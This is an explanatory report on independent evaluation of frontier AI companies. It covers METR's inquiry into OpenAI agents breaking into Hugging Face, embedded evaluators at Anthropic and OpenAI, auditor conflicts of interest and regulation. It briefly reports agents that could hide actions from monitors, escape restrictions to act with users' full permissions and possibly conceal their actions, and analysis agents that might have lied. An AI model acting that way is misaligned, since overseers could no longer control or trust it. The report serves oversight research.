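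The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around their restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the patches.

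### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the investigation that followed shows what outsiders can learn after an incident. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added one about whether the test's design had contributed to the break-in.

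METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI expanded the researchers' access. OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days and gave them about 285 records of what individual agents had done. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more data, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. METR would have written a substantially different report if it had accepted the first set of data. The researchers then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

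METR's access still fell short of its own standard. A day before agreeing to the terms, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder reports that the proposal called for investigators to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the records, but it couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. The investigation's scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned fixes.

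Many of the records ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions mattered, and it wrote that, except where noted, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by thinking about whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators,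 but it stands by its substantive findings. OpenAI used the investigation in its own report on the incident, which METR didn't see before publication and had no mandate to confirm.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had acted on Amodei's call for evaluators inside AI companies. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

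METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The team also cannot access these three kinds of information. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

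METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can redact parts of their work, and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
- The third tier, METR's, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

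SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. After a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report, it is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. One matter to check is a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, which Anthropic disclosed it had not noticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate models, attack their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended.

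Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure behind them, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with a single incident. A permanent team can at least choose what to read and return to it later.

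### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

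Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed public terms. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

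METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, and it has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, a research organisation, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

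Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's, which Mowshowitz quotes and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.

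| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No approval needed | Independent conclusions, but information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or separate proof |
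| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| The evaluator's reply | Can publicly dispute a redaction | Can explain how redactions or a refusal to confirm limit its conclusions |

Critics saw OpenAI's terms as a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed three safety researchers in October, said Altman had overpromised and OpenAI wanted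 to walk the promise back quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed and thought the partners were credible, but agreed that it fell short of the promise.

The critics are right about the terms. An employee can overhear something odd, ask a colleague about it and read the old messages, whereas Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them. But the narrow scope has one advantage, because Apollo must report what it concluded about each of four specific claims and which questions it couldn't assess. Anthropic's broader terms are largely untested. METR's November findings came from the earlier project,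 and METR's embedded team does not appear to have published anything by early December that Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic as past partners in its pilot risk assessments. SpaceX's xAI isn't on that list, although it has given METR access to its models and free computing, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Google, Meta and SpaceX agreed to independent evaluations by signing the White House accord. As of early December, none of the three appears to have announced a team of outsiders working in its offices.

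### Which claims the engagements support

The AAL scale, four proposed grades of confidence in an audit, works better for audits of whole companies than for single questions. In most of these engagements, evaluators had deep access to one thing and no access to anything else, so the levels below are approximate.

| Engagement | Closest level | Claim it makes more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models, 2025 | Below AAL-1, with no internal evidence | o3 is harder to misuse than GPT-4.1, even with some filters relaxed |
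| METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports | AAL-1, for the sections reviewed | The company's private evidence exists and broadly matches its description, where METR says so |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | AAL-1, with unusually deep access to models | Four companies let an outsider study their internal models |
| Tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | AAL-1, with deeper access to one system | Outsiders attacked the monitors and reported what they found |
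| Hugging Face investigation | AAL-1 | OpenAI's account of what its agents did |
| METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | Near AAL-2, for one question | Anthropic's research has accelerated sharply |
| SecureBio's review | AAL-1 at most | Anthropic's account of its biological and chemical safeguards, if the review supports it |

METR's May review gave outsiders less reason to accept Anthropic's assurance about automated research, and the *Frontier Risk Report* gave them less reason to assume that any of the four companies had its internal agents fully under control. The monitoring tests support OpenAI's statement that outsiders tested its monitors, but the only evidence that it fixed the flaws is still its own statement.

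The arrangements of October and November have not yet produced results to grade. Apollo and METR could reach something like AAL-2 at OpenAI on the claims they examine. That would make it more credible that OpenAI's training doesn't teach models to work against the company, but it would not support claims about other matters, such as how well OpenAI protects its model weights. Goodfire's work mostly gives OpenAI better tools, so it doesn't really belong on the scale, and Faculty's role at Anthropic is still too vague to rate.

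METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of completing a full AAL-2 assessment, because it can examine models, incidents and safety practices without negotiating access to each. Such an assessment could make Anthropic's claim to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy much more credible. As long as model architecture stays off limits, METR can't have the white-box access that AAL-3 requires.

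## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls publication

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. Most auditors in other industries depend on the companies they examine for money as well as access. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

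### How a strict auditor loses business

A developer that commissions an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, agrees the scope, and has some say over what is published. It can get a favourable report without bribery by picking a firm known to be easy to work with and leaving its weakest area out of the contract. If the result is bad, it can hire someone else next year, and the auditor knows this while writing the report.

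Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer. If its reports are lenient, it has a 10% chance of losing the contract each year, so it keeps the contract for ten years on average and makes $2 million. If its reports are strict, the chance is 50%, so it keeps the contract for two years on average and makes $400,000. Being strict therefore costs the evaluator an average of $1.6 million in profit.

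A lenient auditor also risks being caught, but if that happens only 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $32 million before honesty is more profitable. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000.

Losing its reputation can hurt an auditor much more than a fine. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen had also earned millions from consulting for Enron, which gave it more to lose by objecting to the company's accounts. However, Scholl says governments now avoid putting large accounting firms out of business because they worry about having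 too few.

A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose ten evaluators examine a developer and four find serious problems. If the developer can block publication, the public may see only six reports, all favourable and accurate. A public list of every evaluation the developer commissioned would at least show that four were missing. Letting a developer remove secrets from a report does less damage than letting it block the report. In its work on four companies' internal agents, METR let the companies decide which non-public evidence it could disclose but gave them no editorial control.

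### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these incentives distort audits comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting factories to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollution.

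On paper, this system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

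The researchers took the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have audits and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
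- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants under the old rules. The table compares the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
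| Re-checkers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the readings taken in re-checks were above it. Many auditors had apparently made up figures just low enough to pass. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

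Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Six months after the last audits, the plants with new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because they released less water pollution. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from accurate reports. An accurate audit may change an AI developer's behavior less if nobody who reads it can impose a penalty.

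Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. Higher fees alone would have let auditors pocket the difference, and if re-checks had been the only change, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

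### Rating agencies before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl, if an agency employee thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give the top grade would have lost its share of a booming market. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

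Scholl's account is brief, but research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports it. Griffin and Tang studied a rating agency in which one team dealt with new business and another monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

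The credit rating agencies had government certification, as licensed AI auditors would. Their bad ratings became apparent when borrowers defaulted. If an AI auditor overlooks a rare danger, the mistake could go unnoticed for much longer, which makes leniency even safer for the auditor.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

AI evaluators are much smaller than the developers they assess, which have raised tens of billions of dollars. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR, one of the best known, received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But its funding is growing fast. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

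METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations such as the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't take money from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. But the companies give it free use of their models.

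Refusing developers' money makes hiring harder for an auditor. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI developers for staff, because judging developers' safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those developers.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients for fair market value. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the client from the evaluation.

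Apollo's rules stop a client from paying for a particular conclusion, but not from choosing another evaluator next time. Gujarat's auditors were under the same pressure to keep their client. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly to test its models, but it wrote in a September blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

METR's policy removes the fee, but METR still depends on being given access. METR acknowledged that concern about future invitations influenced how it drafted its Hugging Face report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends both on who pays and on whether an unfavourable report has consequences for the auditor.

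Donors and former employers may influence evaluators too. Bak-Coleman argues in the blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluators are closely tied to the AI industry through funding from billionaires' foundations and staff who move between evaluators and the industry. Many of these funders are linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI's dangers. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

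These ties could bias a report in either direction. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might welcome alarming findings, while donors who own shares in AI companies might not. Former employees may sympathise with old colleagues, but they also know where to look for problems. METR has criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report and OpenAI's monitoring, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply serve the developers' interests. However, outsiders can't see what it might have written if it had nothing at stake.

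### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. A dispute over how employees may talk to evaluators became public in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts by Korbak, METR's main contact at OpenAI. Korbak said that the company gave the way Korbak communicated with METR as the reason for the firing, but provided no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and suspected that the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

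Balesni said OpenAI's complaint was about talking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni understood this to imply a leak of intellectual property, and denied any leak. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also worried that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

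OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

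Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared, with whom and under which rule. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company has to be able to act against people who mishandle its secrets. But the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, particularly if they don't know what they are allowed to share. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the case as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. However, its terms with Apollo require prior approval of the employees whom Apollo's researchers interview.

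Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would reduce the uncertainty. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Employees who help assessors would need the same protection.

### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and accreditation

The mildest remedies let the developer hire its auditor but restrict who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on auditors selling those companies other services. They also say auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. This last rule could be hard to enforce in AI because many experts hold shares in frontier companies.

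AEF-1, the voluntary standard for AI evaluators, requires disclosure of possible conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore assess a developer while considering its offer of a much better-paid job.

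Closing these gaps would be worthwhile, but disclosure alone is a weak remedy. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew that plants paid their auditors and agreed that the reports were unreliable. Long waiting periods would keep out some of the people who understand frontier models best, and candidates might refuse evaluator jobs that barred them from working for a developer afterwards.

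Rotation is another common proposal. Koivula and Tlaie suggest limiting how long an assessor can work with a single AI company. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that this isn't enough if the company picks the replacement, because an auditor about to leave one plant still needs a good reputation with the others.

Desai, whose firm sells accredited audits, notes that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an independent assessor, and recommends disclosure, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These measures would exclude incompetent evaluators. But the auditors in Gujarat needed technical degrees and certification, and the rating agencies had government approval, and both still had financial reasons to produce bad reports.

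### Checking the auditors

An "auditor of auditors" goes further by examining the auditors' work. The United States created one for the accountants of listed companies in 2002, after Enron. It decides who may audit those companies, investigates bad audits and sets fines, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the country's financial regulator had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the proposal.

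A checker's effect depends on how often it catches bad work and what happens when it does. In the invented example above, the penalty for a false clean report had to exceed $32 million if the chance of exposure was 5%. With a 20% chance, it would have to exceed only $8 million.

Pollution audits are easier to re-check than AI audits. A laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. Two honest teams testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack may get different answers because one is better at bringing out the model's abilities, and the developer may have replaced the model before the second test. A checker could more easily verify simpler things, such as whether an auditor read the records it cites and whether its sample was random. The checker would need the developer's permission, or a legal right, to see the same confidential material as the auditor.

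### Taking the choice away from the developer

If someone other than the audited company assigns the auditor, the auditor can write a strict report without losing its next contract. This was the change in Gujarat that most directly addressed the conflict of interest, and a public body could assign auditors to AI developers too.

The Gujarat lottery wouldn't fully suit frontier AI. The state had dozens of audit firms, all qualified to do much the same job, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. A lottery might assign experts on deceptive models to examine biological weapons safeguards. An official could instead choose auditors from a pool by expertise. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings, where each new auditor must first learn how the client works.

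Scholl also objects that random assignment removes the competition for clients that supporters of private auditing expect to improve auditors' methods. But auditors could still compete on accuracy if the public body gave more work to those whose findings held up best, just as the Gujarat scheme paid such auditors more.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which the leading AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million, based on company spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

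The fund's power to choose auditors matters as much as the pooling of fees. Duflo and colleagues expect that if fees were pooled but plants still chose their auditors, plants could shop around for a lenient one. The audited companies would finance the whole fund, so they could together press it to avoid troublesome assessors or threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would take a law. Whether contributions are voluntary or compulsory, a developer could still refuse access unless it had to admit whoever the fund sends.

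### Insurers with their own capital at risk

An insurer has a reason to examine a developer properly, because it pays if something goes wrong. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance. A developer could still look for the least demanding insurer, but a careless insurer would lose its own money, unlike a careless auditor, whose mistakes mostly cost other people money.

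Insurers may have more reason to invest in safety than their customers do. LawAI, the same institute, uses the example of fire. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that doesn't burn.

Evidence from existing insurance markets is less encouraging. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their business customers use or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to price the risk, but they did little to reduce it and never developed the means to verify customers' security.

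The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Both problems mainly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer of a handful of frontier developers could require access as a condition of cover and hire evaluators to use it. The most severe risks would still be a problem, because an insurer whose policy pays up to $10 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has no financial reason to prevent the larger one in particular. It may also collect premiums for many years before anyone makes a claim, much as the rating agencies collected fees.

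### Paying auditors to find faults

A government could also pay auditors according to what they find. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways of doing this in a mathematical model of a market of AI companies and the private regulators that oversee them. Under "bounty" incentives, a regulator earns a reward for catching an unsafe company. Under "vigilant" incentives, every regulator receives a payment, which it loses if it fails to catch an unsafe company. In the model, vigilant incentives help the market improve safety.

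The reason is clearest for a company that cuts corners only when its regulator is lax. Suppose careful oversight costs a regulator 2 and the payment is 10. Under the bounty, a careful regulator finds nothing wrong because the company behaves, and ends up with −2. A lax regulator doesn't notice the cut corners and ends up with 0, so regulators do better by being lax. Under the vigilant scheme, the careful regulator keeps 10 − 2 = 8 and the lax one loses its payment.

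This requires someone else to discover what the lax regulator missed. If the government finds out only 10% of the time, the lax regulator expects to keep 9 and is again better off than the careful one. With these numbers, the careful regulator does better only if the government discovers more than one in five failures. That may be realistic for faulty chatbots but seems much harder for the secret theft of model weights.

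Bounties can also encourage auditors to exaggerate trivial faults. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding auditors whose readings were close to the re-checkers', not those who found more pollution.

### Licensed private verifiers or public inspectors

Several proposals would have government-licensed private organisations audit AI developers. In a version that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023, governments set the safety outcomes they want and developers pay licensed private regulators for oversight. Dean Ball compares his proposal, which he calls "private governance", to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs) and has turned the idea into model legislation, which lawmakers in Washington and several states have taken up.

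Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and officials understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to improve their tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts part of the critics' case. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

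Scholl doubts that a licence would prevent this. In Fathom's proposal, a verifier can lose its licence if it fails to ensure the required outcomes, but Scholl expects verifiers to apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost. Some buyers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because the buyers wouldn't bear most of the harm. Scholl adds that under Fathom's plan, a verifier couldn't impose a meaningful penalty without cutting off its own income. Hadfield and Clark's version does allow such penalties.

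AI Frontiers makes a similar objection to all of these proposals, because developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. The proposals could be changed to fix this, since a government that licenses verifiers could also assign them. The argument about expertise doesn't require the developer to choose.

Alternatively, officials can do some or all of the audit work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries and divided each audit into three steps, which were designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where the potential harm to third parties was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, they were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices,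 private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and officials judged only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could carry out governance and security audits and tests that need only ordinary access. This division seems sensible because developers have the most reason to want a friendly auditor for the tests that reveal the most secrets.

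The study describes how regimes divide the work but, as it acknowledges, doesn't measure which divisions prevent more harm. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet the FAA missed the danger in the 737 MAX partly because it relied on what Boeing told it.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and is unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Officials who answer to such a government might be as reluctant to fail a leading developer as an auditor paid by that developer would be.

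They would also need enough staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety. They suggest paying for public institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees.

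## Laws, pledges and market rewards that affect the choice

Many developers would rather check themselves than be audited, however well a government designs its audit system. Governments and buyers can change that by penalizing companies that refuse an audit, rewarding those that accept one, or punishing false safety claims. They can also ask companies to volunteer.

### The White House accord

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary process for officials to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'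 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on dates for these layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
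| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

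The last date is worded more weakly than the others. The companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard points out. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Since each may hire an "auditor or evaluator", either a three-week test of one system or a year-long examination of the whole company could satisfy the wording. None of the four promises commits a company to publishing the auditor's findings.

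The audit is also narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's wording, under which the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could confirm that weak controls work as planned. The company also has until the end of January to write its minimum standards, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

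Companies that break these promises face no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord leaves open turning the measures into law, which could give companies a reason to behave well. But Trump also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so that threat is not very strong.

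Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the next day that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the companies' technology. The signatures alone gave outsiders little reason for that confidence, because none of the signatories had yet appointed an auditor under the accord. All six companies made the same promise, and signing required almost nothing of them. Outsiders will be better able to distinguish the companies in January if the companies disclose which auditors they hired and on what terms.

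### When European law requires an outsider

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves without an outside certifier. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that sells AI for hiring or lending checks its own quality management and technical documents, then declares that the system complies.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied recognised European standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an assessor that a national government has designated. Whether a company needs an outside check can therefore depend on which standards are available, including the quality-management standard published in July. Products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, follow the procedures in those laws, which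 often involve a notified body.

The EU AI Act covers frontier models under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require a notified body to certify these models.

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. They can skip the independent testing if a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the full assessment, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none.

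A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act in some other way. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the rules for general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But having no outside evaluator is not automatically a breach, so the fine puts more pressure on developers to manage risks than to let outsiders evaluate them.

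### Three state laws and one compulsory audit

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for frontier developers. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

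| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
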